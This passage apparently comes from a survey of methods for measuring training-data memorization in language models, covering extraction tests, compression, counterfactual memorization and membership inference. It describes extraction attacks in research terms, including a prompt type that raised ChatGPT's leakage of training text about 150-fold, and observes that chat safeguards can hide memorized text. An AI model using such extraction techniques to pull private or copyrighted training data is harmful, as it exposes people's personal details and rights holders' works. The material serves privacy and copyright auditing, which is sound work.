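| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | One passage | None reported |

Over 50 tokens, these tiny thresholds correspond to a geometric mean probability of between 29% and 38% per token, which is how well the model predicted the easiest passage in a new book by the same author. The 0.1% rule requires about 87% per token.

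Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, yet its scores look almost the same as those of his later novel. Presence in the training data therefore does not guarantee memorization. The result is also a useful check on the method, since it shows that the method does not find memorization in every book.

The book test has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because neighbouring windows share most of their text and so aren't independent, and because the threshold depends on the single most predictable passage in one control book. If the model had seen neither of two similar books of equal length, the most predictable passage in the first would have a roughly even chance of being more predictable than any in the second. One passage above the threshold, as in *Killer Instinct*, is therefore not evidence of memorization, but two-thirds of a novel above it is, especially when most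 of that text exceeds it by a factor of 100,000 or more. A small part of the two-thirds may still be quotation, because Cooper and colleagues removed quoted text only from the control books.

Most of these passages would never appear in practice. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage once. Cooper and colleagues' definition of extractable memorization therefore also requires a realistic number of attempts.

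### Prior-aware memorization

In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) examined sequences that the usual criterion would label as memorized in the largest OPT and LLaMA models they tested. They found that between 55% and 90% of these sequences were statistically likely text.

In their example, the prompt is "The murder was committed by" and the model continues with "John Doe". The name may be likely only because it is a common placeholder. To detect such cases, they compare the probability of a suffix after its own prefix with its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data:

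ratio = P(suffix | its own prefix) / average P(suffix | random prefix)

A sequence counts as prior-aware memorized if the suffix is likely enough after its own prefix and the ratio is above a threshold. Testing for this requires only the model under test and a sample of its training data, whereas counterfactual memorization requires training new models. In a small experiment with 50 named entities, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71.

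For the main results, Tiwari and colleagues used 5,000 random prefixes per estimate. Some suffixes were four-token names of people, places and organizations, and others were 50 tokens long. The failure rate was as high as 90% for the names. They also tested 1,000 passages from a public extraction challenge, each of which occurs exactly once in the Pile. About 40% of those that met the usual criterion still counted as statistically common.

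| | Cooper and colleagues | Tiwari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OLMo 2 | OPT and LLaMA |
| Text | Wikipedia | The Pile and Common Crawl, a broad collection of web pages |
| Suffix length | 10 and 50 tokens | 4 and 50 tokens |
| Baseline | Other passages, unseen in training, each after its own prefix | The same suffix after random prefixes |
| Threshold | Chosen to give a known false-positive rate | Average ratio for a few stock phrases |

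The results agree for short suffixes. A model can write "United States of America" without having memorized any particular page, and a test that uses four-token names should produce even more false matches than one that uses ten tokens of Wikipedia text.

Findings on 50-token suffixes disagree, but only partly because of the baselines. Random prefixes can be used to test whether a suffix is likely in any context, but not whether it is easy to predict in its own context. Suppose a training passage counts from 1 to 40 and the suffix begins at 21. Any good model will continue the count, but the same numbers are very unlikely after a random news story. The ratio of the suffix's probability after its own prefix to its probability after random prefixes is therefore very high, and the sequence is counted as memorized. Comparing it with similar lists of numbers that the model hasn't seen would exclude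 it.

The threshold is a bigger problem. Tiwari and colleagues set it by averaging the ratio over seven short stock phrases and five longer ones, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". But the second half of a stock phrase is far more likely after its first half than after a random passage, so stock phrases can also have high ratios. If so, the threshold is too high and the test will miss memorized text. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

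Some of the published scores are also hard to reconcile with the definition. For example, the name of Leon Jaworski, the Watergate special prosecutor, has a low ratio of 3. A name is listed as apparently memorized only if its probability after its own prefix is at least 1%, so a ratio of 3 would mean that the model produces Jaworski's name after a random passage at least once in 300 attempts, which is not believable.

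The previous section's comparison on a sample of the Pile provides some independent evidence on the size of the effect. GPT-2 completed 6% of passages and GPT-Neo 40%, which suggests that about 15% of GPT-Neo's successes were predictable, or fewer if GPT-2 had seen some of the same passages. That sample contained many heavily repeated passages, so the share could be higher for ordinary text. The Pile also contains code, logs and tables, which are easier to predict than Wikipedia prose. It is therefore plausible that the predictable share for long suffixes is higher than Cooper and colleagues' figure, but the evidence that it is more than half is weak. Running both tests on the same passages would settle most of the disagreement.

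### Whether extraction is evidence at all

Some researchers question whether reproducing a text shows that the model trained on it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so in about 152,000 cases. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them.

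Many of these survivors came from templates. One was a genealogy site's page about the origins, crest and coat of arms of the Irish McSweeney family. The site has nearly identical pages for other surnames, so a model can still learn the template after the McSweeney text is deleted. Liu and colleagues then also deleted text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a target, which removed 31% of the training data. The new model completed only about 1% of the sequences, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication of the exact-deletion experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many of the documents that this model completed were software licences and other boilerplate, which also tend to exist in many slightly different copies.

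Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They took recent texts that were very unlikely to be in the models' training data, including a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one experiment they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, at different places in each copy. After a little further training on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed Karpathy's original post exactly.

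Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies of a text are training data too, so a model that completes the text has memorized it. Liu and colleagues' own experiment supports this. They searched the original training data for near-copies of some randomly chosen survivors and found them every time. They found no survivor that the model had composed more creatively. Liu and colleagues were mainly criticizing the common practice of deciding whether a text was in the training data by looking for shared runs of tokens, and Cooper and colleagues also reject a definition based on exact copies.

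An exact completion of a long, unpredictable passage shows that the model learned the text, but not which copy it learned from. If a model reproduces a newspaper's article word for word, the newspaper cannot tell from the output alone whether the developer copied its website or another site that had quoted the article at length.

Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on 64-token sequences of web text, then compared how often greedy decoding completed training sequences with how often it completed 10,000 unseen sequences. With very small training sets and 32-token prefixes, the models completed every training sequence. As the sets grew well beyond what the models could store, the rate fell and leveled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for unseen text. Morris and colleagues concluded that, with a large enough training set and no duplicates, generalization explains every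 successful extraction.

Cooper and colleagues give the same reply about near-copies, but it is weaker here because Morris and colleagues took care to remove duplicates. They started with FineWeb, a web dataset whose makers had already removed duplicates, and then removed the further 1–2% of sequences that became duplicates when cut to 64 tokens. This step would catch identical sequences but not necessarily two genealogy pages with different surnames. Near-copies may therefore account for some of the completions of unseen text, but how many is unknown, so the reply is reasonable but unproven.

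Even if the result is entirely correct, it does not make extraction unreliable as evidence. Morris and colleagues compared training text with similar unseen text, as Cooper and colleagues recommend, and that comparison gives no grounds for claiming memorization when the two extraction rates are equal. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 37 of the 5,000 training passages with 50-token suffixes but only one of the 5,000 later passages. The most likely reason the two experiments differ is that Morris and colleagues had removed repeated text, which is common in real training sets. Their finding may well hold for most web pages that occur once, but we can infer little from it about a novel with dozens of copies in the training data.

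The finding is also about averages, so it could miss a single memorized page, such as the one with the home address, just as the random samples in the previous section could.

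## Extractable memorization: what an outsider can obtain

Most of the tests so far prompt a model with text from its training set, which outsiders usually don't have. Nasr and colleagues (2023) define memorized text as extractable if someone without the training set could construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. A stranger who types the name of the resident in the hypothetical training set and gets the home address has extracted it. A developer who gets the address by typing the 50 tokens that precede it on the web page has shown only that it is discoverable.

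To measure extractable memorization, researchers have to choose prompts without using the training data and then recognize training text in the output. Researchers extracted 600 examples from GPT-2, about 0.00001% of its training data, and recognized them by searching Google by hand. Nasr and colleagues automated the check, which let them examine far more output.

### Checking a billion tokens of output

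Nasr and colleagues used random five-token snippets from Wikipedia to prompt nine models whose training sets are public, and generated a billion tokens from each. They then searched for the output in an index of the model's training set, and counted a match if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared there word for word. They chose this length by comparing the training sets with news articles written after the sets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

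Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output tokens belonged to such matches. This share can be misleading, because a model that outputs the same licence thousands of times will have a high share even if it leaks only one document. Nasr and colleagues therefore also counted distinct 50-token strings and found between 365,000 and 2.9 million per model.

The number of training strings found depends heavily on how much output the researchers generate. A billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B, the largest GPT-Neo model, contained about 590,000 distinct training strings, from which a statistical estimate put the total at 3.6 million or more. Generating 500 times as much output produced over 30 million. The amount of output can also change how models rank. The smaller Pythia 1.4B yielded more training text than GPT-Neo 6B at first, but it began to repeat itself sooner and fell behind.

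### How far extractable and discoverable text overlap

Nasr and colleagues also compared their GPT-Neo 6B results with an earlier test of discoverable memorization on the same model. The table shows how many passages from that test each method found.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted | 1,799 | 618 | 2,417 |
| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 | 14,230 |
| Total | 5,010 | 11,637 | 16,647 |

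Random five-token prompts, which require no knowledge of the training data, recovered 36% of the discoverable passages. They also recovered 618 passages that the discoverable test missed, or 11% of all passages found by either method. These percentages do not apply to the whole training set. The model completed 30% of the passages in this sample, whereas models of that period typically completed about 1% of their training data from prompts of similar length.

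The extraction count is a lower bound on what outsiders can obtain, because more or better prompts would probably yield some of the other 3,211 discoverable passages. Researchers had treated the discoverable count as an upper bound because they assumed that no outsider could do better than someone who has the true prefix. The 618 passages show that outsiders sometimes can. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding is the reason, since it misses text that the model often produces when sampling, like passage B in the opening section. An unrelated prompt may also work better than the true prefix.

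Both tests probably missed some memorized passages. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If we treat the two tests as two catches, the estimate is 5,010 × 2,417 / 1,799, or about 6,700 memorized passages, which is about 1,100 more than the tests found between them. The method assumes that every passage is equally easy to find, but both tests found heavily repeated passages more easily, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

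### Adversarial compression

The original definition allows any prompt, including one that contains the text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed to count a training text as memorized only if a prompt shorter than the text produces it. Their measure is

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

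and a text counts as memorized if the ratio is above 1. A program searches for the prompt, which is usually gibberish. Since it may miss a shorter one, the measured ratio is a lower bound. The program needs the target text from the start, so the measure is better suited to testing whether a model has stored a known text than to finding out what a stranger could obtain.

The first checks were encouraging. In Pythia 1.4B, almost half of a set of famous quotations had ratios above 1. Some Wikipedia sentences also had ratios above 1, mostly stock sentences that appear many times online. None of the 100 random strings or the Associated Press sentences published after the model's training had a ratio above 1.

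Cooper and colleagues then found the counterexample from the previous section, Jalen Brunson's 2026 remark. Its ratio was 1.05 in Llama 2 13B, with 22 tokens in the prompt and 23 in the remark. The famous Wayne Gretzky line, which the model may well have memorized, had a ratio of only 1.21.

A prompt can completely specify a longer text because the number of tokens is a poor measure of information. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each token of a gibberish prompt can carry up to 15 bits, and 22 tokens can carry up to 330. Ordinary sentences are much more predictable. If the model needs four bits per token to specify an unfamiliar sentence, a 23-token sentence takes only 92 bits. The definition doesn't rule out a shorter prompt for such a sentence, though the search may not find one.

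The counterexample has weaknesses. Schwarzschild and colleagues require the model to produce the exact text by greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues instead accepted a prompt if the geometric mean probability of the target's tokens was at least 90%, which for 23 tokens guarantees only about a 9% chance of sampling the exact text. They loosened the rule because the original program stopped too early in 11 of their 16 runs, with prompts that did not produce the target. They also note that a penalty for words that the prompt shares with the target could bring the ratio for Brunson's remark below 1. Even so, a ratio slightly above 1 is weak evidence of memorization.

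Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, provide some evidence on how often such searches succeed with text that a model has not memorized. They count a text as memorized only if the search finds enough different prompts that produce it. They require more prompts for longer texts and for texts that the model continues well from their opening words. They tested 95 famous quotations on five Pythia models, and searches succeeded on average 60–90% of the time for quotations they classed as memorized and 2–10% of the time for the rest.

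This gap is partly circular, because Dang and Mohaisen used the success of the same searches to decide which quotations were memorized. They had two other checks:

- **Random strings.** The search never succeeded on 1,000 strings of random tokens. But a model is much less likely to produce gibberish than an ordinary new sentence, so this says little about remarks like Brunson's.
- **Reworded quotations.** After they changed up to two words in each quotation, only 3 of the 95 counted as memorized in Pythia 6.9B, compared with 84% of the originals. However, the search often produced the original wording instead, which suggests that the memorized version got in the way. New sentences might be easier to produce.

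The evidence so far suggests that prompt search rarely succeeds on unseen text, but we don't yet know how often it does. Testing it on a few thousand quotations that first appeared after a model was trained would give a false-positive rate and a better threshold than 1.

### Adding a threshold and a query budget

In 2026 Cooper and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of extractable memorization. The researcher first fixes the prompts, the sampling rule and the number of attempts, called the query budget. A text is then extractably memorized if it meets two conditions:

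1. Its generation probability is above a threshold calibrated on comparable text that the model has never seen.
2. The model is nearly certain to produce it within the query budget. In their example, this means a probability of at least 95%.

They applied both conditions to *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, with a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage.

| Share of the book | Exact text | Within five edits |
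|---|---|---|
| Above the memorization threshold | 68.5% | At least 51.5% |
| Obtainable within 100,000 attempts per passage | 12.3% | At least 18.7% |

The near-verbatim figures are lower bounds because the method used to estimate near-verbatim probabilities misses many unlikely passages. In the first row, the true near-verbatim figure must be at least 68.5%, since exact text is also within five edits.

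More than half of the book is therefore memorized but not extractable verbatim within this budget. A passage needs a generation probability of about one in 33,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts. For a 50-token passage, that is a geometric mean of 81% per token. The memorization threshold for this book, 10⁻²¹, corresponds to a mean of only 38%.

Cooper and colleagues chose 100,000 attempts as an illustration. At 50 tokens each, extracting a single passage could take five million tokens of output, which a publisher preparing a lawsuit might pay for but an ordinary reader would not. The right number of attempts therefore depends on who the researcher assumes is trying to extract the text.

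It also matters who could have written the prompts. In this experiment each prompt was the preceding 50 tokens of the novel, so the figures measure what someone who already has a copy can extract. The 2026 definition leaves the choice of prompts open and no longer requires that the person lack the training data. That change matters little for a novel that anyone can buy, but a great deal for the page with the home address. A privacy audit based on the 2026 definition should use only prompts that a stranger could write.

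### Reproduction without an attack

Someone who never tries to extract training text may still receive some. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared how much text models reproduce with and without an attack. Their framework, PropMe, requires a searchable index of the model's whole training set, so they used three models with public data:

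- Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on openly licensed English text called Common Pile.
- DFM Decoder, which its developers made by training Comma further on a mixture of Danish text and Common Pile. Barmina and colleagues checked its output against each source separately.
- OLMo 3 32B, trained mostly on web text. The index of its training set takes up 52 terabytes.

For each combination of model, training data and prompt type, the table shows how many of 10,000 outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data.

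| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9–41.4% |
| Everyday sentences written by volunteers | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences from unseen sources similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |

Another setting used a single common word, such as "The", as the prompt. Three of the four combinations reproduced about as much text from one word as from the opening of a training document, when measured by near-verbatim overlap.

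Everyday sentences often appear in training data. Of 2,000 English sentences collected for the test, 826 appeared in OLMo 3's training set. Barmina and colleagues removed these so that the prompts would not contain whole training sentences.

To compare reproduction with and without an attack, they use a propensity score:

propensity = rate without an attack / (rate without an attack + rate with an attack)

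The attack is the prompt taken from a training document. A score of 0.5 means the model reproduces the same amount with or without the attack, and a lower score means it reproduces more under attack. For OLMo 3 with no prompt, the score for long matches is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0) = 0.82. For the two kinds of sentences, scores range from 0.035 to 0.22. The score is relative, so a model with a rate of 0.1% in both conditions gets the same 0.5 as one with a rate of 10% in both. Barmina and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both rates alongside the score.

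The high rates without a prompt are less alarming than they seem, because many of the matches are code or boilerplate. Of 100 matching outputs examined from OLMo 3, 72 were code or coding exercises. Comma's matches were mostly licences, code and template pages, and the Danish matches were mostly formulaic notices from old newspapers. DFM Decoder's rate against Common Pile is only 1.9% because the model mostly writes Danish without a prompt. Repeated boilerplate does not explain every match, since 6.6% of Comma's outputs without a prompt contain a long run that occurs only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% under attack.

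The search of the whole training set also found many matches that the usual discoverable test misses. When the prompt came from a training document, the model produced that document's true next 50 tokens in only 1.0–2.2% of outputs, and most of the long matches came from other documents.

These are base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. Few people use them, and fewer still with an empty prompt. The results for sentences are closer to ordinary use, but they do not cover questions about a particular book or article by name.

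### Chat assistants and real conversations

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as a travel blog post or an explanation for a beginner, to chat assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that are now several generations old. They compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word online. They found similar rates in public collections of real conversations with older models.

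Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so many of these matches are stock phrases. Longer matches were much rarer, with about 2.5% of answers containing a match of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. Explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing.

Two comparisons help separate memorization from common phrasing. When people wrote stories and explanations for the same prompts, their text overlapped less with the web than the models' text did, and the median person had no 50-character match. Aerni and colleagues also asked the models for news articles about real events. The overlap was almost twice as high for events before the model's training cutoff as for later ones. This suggests that the model had memorized some of the earlier coverage, but that about half of the overlap for earlier events would have occurred anyway, through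 stock phrases or text from older articles.

Copyright lawsuits have produced much larger samples of real use. A court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that it complied. The company's expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction among them, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Microsoft reports that among 8.2 million conversations with its assistant Copilot, 24 responses shared at least 30 words with one of the books in the case, according to Abu-Fadel's *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (2026).

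These figures come from the defendants, and the *New York Times* rejects the conclusions Microsoft draws from them. They are consistent with the results of Aerni and colleagues, who counted short matches with any web page, whereas the companies counted longer matches with particular works. A count of one to three per million conversations is good evidence that users seldom receive long passages from those works. But few users ask for text from the works, so the count does not measure how much of it the weights contain.

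Some copying in chat logs does not come from memorization. An expert for the publishers found that 59,545 of the Copilot conversations shared at least 16 words with news content given to the system as a basis for its answers. The model could have copied those words from the supplied article, as it does with a "repeat after me" prompt.

### What a low extraction rate can mean

When the training data is secret, the measured rate depends on what the researcher can search instead. For such models, Nasr and colleagues searched a nine-terabyte index of four public datasets. The result is a lower bound, because memorized text missing from the index goes uncounted. Models from different companies are also hard to compare, because a model whose training data resembles the index will appear to memorize more. But the index probably does not explain why Mistral 7B produced 13 times as many distinct matches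 as Falcon 7B, because the index included part of Falcon's training data.

Safeguards can also lower the extraction rate without removing memorized text from the weights. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues first tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, with prompts much like those they had used on other models. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to long matches, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that was not trained for chat, and ChatGPT looked safer than any other model they had tested. They then found a kind of prompt that raised the rate about 150-fold, and they extracted more than 10,000 distinct training examples for $200.

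Dang and Mohaisen found a similar effect in newer models. By their measure, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had memorized 89.5% of the famous quotations when they tested it as a plain text model, but only 20% when they used the chat format. For Qwen3 14B, the figures were 82.1% and 68.4%. Each model's weights were the same in both tests, so the differences cannot come from what the model stored.

Even training a model to forget a text may only hide it. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but many still had compression ratios above 1. This supports the same conclusion as the ChatGPT result, but it is weaker evidence because of the doubts about that threshold.

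How much this matters depends on whether the concern is privacy or copyright. A safeguard that reliably stops a chatbot from giving out the home address reduces the risk to the resident, even though the address is still in the weights. It does not settle whether the weights contain a copy of a novel. Filters on a company's servers also offer no protection once the weights are public. To check what a safeguard is hiding, a developer can run the same extraction test on the model before chat training and without output filters.

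## Counterfactual memorization and membership inference

A matched comparison uses other texts to estimate how a model would have done on a passage without training on it. A more direct way to find out is to train some models with the passage and others without it. Counterfactual memorization is the average difference between the two groups:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

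Membership inference relies on the same contrast between models trained with and without a given example. The researcher starts with a single model and tries to work out which group it belongs to.

### Training hundreds of models on random subsets

Zhang and colleagues measured performance by per-token accuracy, which is how often a model's top choice for the next token is correct when it is given the true text up to that point. A score of 0.3 therefore means that training on a document raised accuracy on it by 30 percentage points.

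Training a separate pair of models for every document would cost far too much. The results would also be mostly noise, because two training runs differ by chance even if their data differ by only one document. Zhang and colleagues used a cheaper procedure:

1. Take about 2.1 million documents from a dataset.
2. Train 400 models, each on a different random quarter of the documents.
3. For each document, divide the models into the 100 or so that trained on it and the 300 or so that did not.
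4. Subtract the average accuracy of the second group from that of the first.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets, RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B (Wikipedia), and used the same 400 to measure memorization of every document in that dataset. To check whether 400 were enough, they split the models into separate groups and compared the document rankings from each group. The rankings already agreed closely with 96 models per group.

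Invented numbers for the hypothetical training set show what the score picks out.

| Text | Accuracy of models trained with it | Accuracy of models trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the software licence | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| The home address | 95% | 10% | 0.85 |
| One of the 40 copies of the novel | 70% | 69% | 0.01 |

The licence has a counterfactual memorization score of zero because the model learns the same words from thousands of other copies, while the address scores high because it appears on only one page.

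A website's templated notices about stock options scored about 0.04 for counterfactual memorization, while a news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. The highest scores, up to about 0.65, went mostly to oddly formatted text, such as articles in capital letters, flattened tables and pages that mix languages. A high score therefore shows that a text is unusual, but not necessarily that it is sensitive.

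A score can be low because the text is easy to predict without training on it, or because it is so irregular that even models trained on it learn little. The two averages distinguish these cases, so researchers should report both.

These models had only 112 million parameters and made 60 passes over their data, although they began to overfit after about five. In RealNews, roughly 85% of documents reached a peak score between 0.1 and 0.2. Such scores were normal for this heavily repeated training but might be unusual in a large model that had seen the text once.

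### Influence on other texts

A researcher can also use the same 400 models to measure how a training document affects a different text, by comparing the two groups' accuracy on that text. Zhang and colleagues call the difference counterfactual influence, so a document's memorization is its influence on itself.

The strongest influence was between near-identical documents. A Reuters article about archaeologists in Israel had an influence of 0.38 on a copy from another web address, equal to the article's memorization score. The influence between two versions of a report about Pope Benedict XVI was 0.12, and between two differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game it was 0.07. Most documents had almost no influence on a randomly chosen text.

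Influence suits a privacy audit better than memorization does, because a model can leak a fact in new wording. An auditor could test for this by writing a sentence in which a stranger asks where the resident lives, followed by the address, and measuring how much training on the original page raises the model's accuracy on the address. In these small models, influence mostly depended on shared wording. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would also carry information between texts that share meaning but few words.

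### Choosing what to remove

Among the about 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between a document's counterfactual memorization and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Tests that prompt for training text usually find a positive correlation, because models reproduce heavily copied passages most often.

The difference comes from what the researcher removes. Suppose a researcher applies Zhang and colleagues' procedure to the novel with 40 copies, each in a separate document. A model trained without one particular copy still trains on about ten of the other 39, and has about a one in 75,000 chance of training on none of them. The procedure therefore compares models trained on about eleven copies with models trained on about ten, so the score is close to zero even if every model can recite whole chapters.

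A researcher can instead remove every copy, or choose some other unit.

| What the researcher removes | What the difference measures | Texts that score high in the hypothetical set |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | The effect of that copy | The address page |
| All near-copies of a text | The effect of having that text in the training data at all | The address page, the novel and the licence |
| All data about one person | What the model learned about that person from their data | The address, even if several pages gave it |
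| One work, with its quotations and extracts | What the model learned from the work by any route | The novel |

Removing one copy of the novel gives the publisher the wrong comparison, because the model learned to reproduce it from many copies. Removing every copy of a text fixes this, but then the licence also scores high, because few models would produce its exact wording without having seen it. The researcher then has to exclude the licence on other grounds, such as its terms of use.

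It is also hard to decide where a unit ends. Reviews quote the novel, study guides reprint scenes from it, and fans post favourite passages. Liu and colleagues' deletion experiments show how much the boundary matters. A model retrained without exact copies of the target sequences still completed many of them, but one retrained without partial overlaps as well completed almost none. But the wider deletion removed so much other text that the second model lost much more than the targets.

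A person's data are even harder to collect, because pages may refer to them by a nickname or give their address without their name. Developers who use differential privacy also have to decide what counts as one unit of data, because the guarantee limits the effect of a single unit.

### When extraction gives the same answer

Extraction and counterfactual memorization look like rival definitions. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, show that extraction is an estimate of counterfactual memorization under one assumption. Let performance be 1 if the model reproduces the text and 0 if it does not. The effect of training on the text is

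effect = performance with training on the text − performance without it

If the model would never have reproduced the text without training on it, the second term is zero and the effect equals the first term, which is the result of the extraction test. Lesci and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for long, complex strings but not for short or simple ones.

A matched comparison estimates the missing term. If Cooper and colleagues had assumed this term was zero in their Wikipedia experiment, about 5% of the apparent memorization would have been false with 50-token suffixes, and about 25% with 10-token suffixes.

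The assumption also depends on the unit removed. If the researcher removes one copy of the novel, the model can still reproduce it from the others, so both terms are 1 and the effect is zero. If the researcher removes all copies, the second term falls to almost zero, and extraction and counterfactual memorization agree.

They can also disagree because extraction gives only a yes or a no. In the opening section's example, training on the web page made the home address 100,000 times more likely, but an extraction test with a realistic query budget would still give an effect of zero. The increase does show up in the logarithm of the probability, which Lesci and colleagues use as their main measure of performance. It gives a stranger no practical way to get the address, but it could help someone establish that the page was in the training set.

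### Contextual memorization

When developers train a model on the same data repeatedly, its loss on an unseen text usually falls at first and later rises, as the model begins to fit the details of its training examples too closely. The gap between models trained with and without a text can therefore widen because the second group got worse. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, proposed contextual memorization to remove this part of the gap. They compare the current loss of the model trained with the text against the lowest loss that a model trained without it reaches at any point:

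contextual score = (lowest loss without the text − current loss with it) / lowest loss without the text

Their version of the counterfactual score has the same form but uses the loss on the text from a model trained without it, after the same number of passes through the data. A negative value of either score counts as zero. The following losses are invented.

| Passes | Loss with the text | Loss without it | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
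|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

After two passes, the model trained with the text has a lower loss on it than the model trained without it. But the model trained without it will later reach a loss of 0.8, so the difference does not yet count as contextual memorization. After six passes, that model predicts the text worse than before, which raises the counterfactual score but not the contextual one. Its lowest loss can never be higher than its loss at a given point in training, so contextual memorization never begins earlier than counterfactual memorization and never has a higher score.

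Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures mainly on artificial languages, for which they knew the exact rules for generating strings. In one experiment, they trained Mistral 7B on a language with three test strings of different frequencies. They first used a fixed threshold, counting a string as memorized once its loss fell below 0.2. The most frequent string reached this threshold after 6 epochs (passes through the data), the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. By the contextual and counterfactual measures, the model memorized the rarest string first and the most frequent last.

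The comparison model was trained on data with every copy of the string removed, so leftover copies do not explain the reversal. The frequent strings used common rules that the comparison model could learn from other strings, so it predicted them fairly well without training on them. They therefore had to reach a lower loss to count as memorized.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that frequency is not strongly linked to contextual memorization. This probably does not apply to the novel. In the languages they use, a string is frequent because it follows common rules, which also make it easy to predict. People copy a novel because they like it, but its sentences remain hard to predict for a model that has never seen them. The finding applies better to templates and stock phrases.

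Their results on fixed thresholds are more general. When the model was at its best on unseen strings, a threshold of 0.2 classified none of the strings in a less predictable language as memorized, but almost all of those in a more predictable one. By the contextual measure, the model had memorized nearly all the strings in the less predictable language. When the researchers increased the training set from 16 to 1,024 strings, memorization rose according to the fixed threshold but fell according to the other two measures. The larger set made the model better at predicting strings in general, and a fixed threshold counts that improvement as memorization.

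Contextual memorization is useful for studying how memorization interferes with learning. Counterfactual memorization is better for privacy, because an attacker can exploit any difference between the two groups of models, even if it arises because one group got worse. The choice matters less for models trained on most of their data only once, because their loss on unseen text usually falls until the end of training, so the final loss is also the lowest.

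### From an average difference to a decision about one model

A leading method of membership inference is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. To test whether a target model trained on a text, the attacker

1. trains reference models in the same way as the target, some with the text and some without it;
2. records the loss of each reference model on the text and fits a distribution to each group;
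3. calculates how probable the target's loss is under each distribution; and
4. divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

A high ratio suggests that the target trained on the text. Counterfactual memorization uses only the difference between the two averages, whereas LiRA also uses the spread within each group. The next table compares two invented texts whose losses are normally distributed within each group.

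| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of models trained with the text | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average loss of models trained without it | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio if the target's loss is 2.05 | 55 | 1.06 |

Models memorize the two texts equally, as measured by average loss. But the same result from the target model is strong evidence that it trained on A and almost no evidence that it trained on B, because the loss on B varies so much between training runs.

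Researchers usually summarize an attack's success by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training set (a member) scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it (a non-member). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

### Strong attacks on 4,000 models

Because LiRA needs so many reference models, most research on language models has used weaker attacks, such as checking whether the loss is low. These have often done no better than guessing. Some papers reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they used texts from after the training cutoff as non-members, so the attacks may have detected when a text was written rather than whether the model was trained on it.

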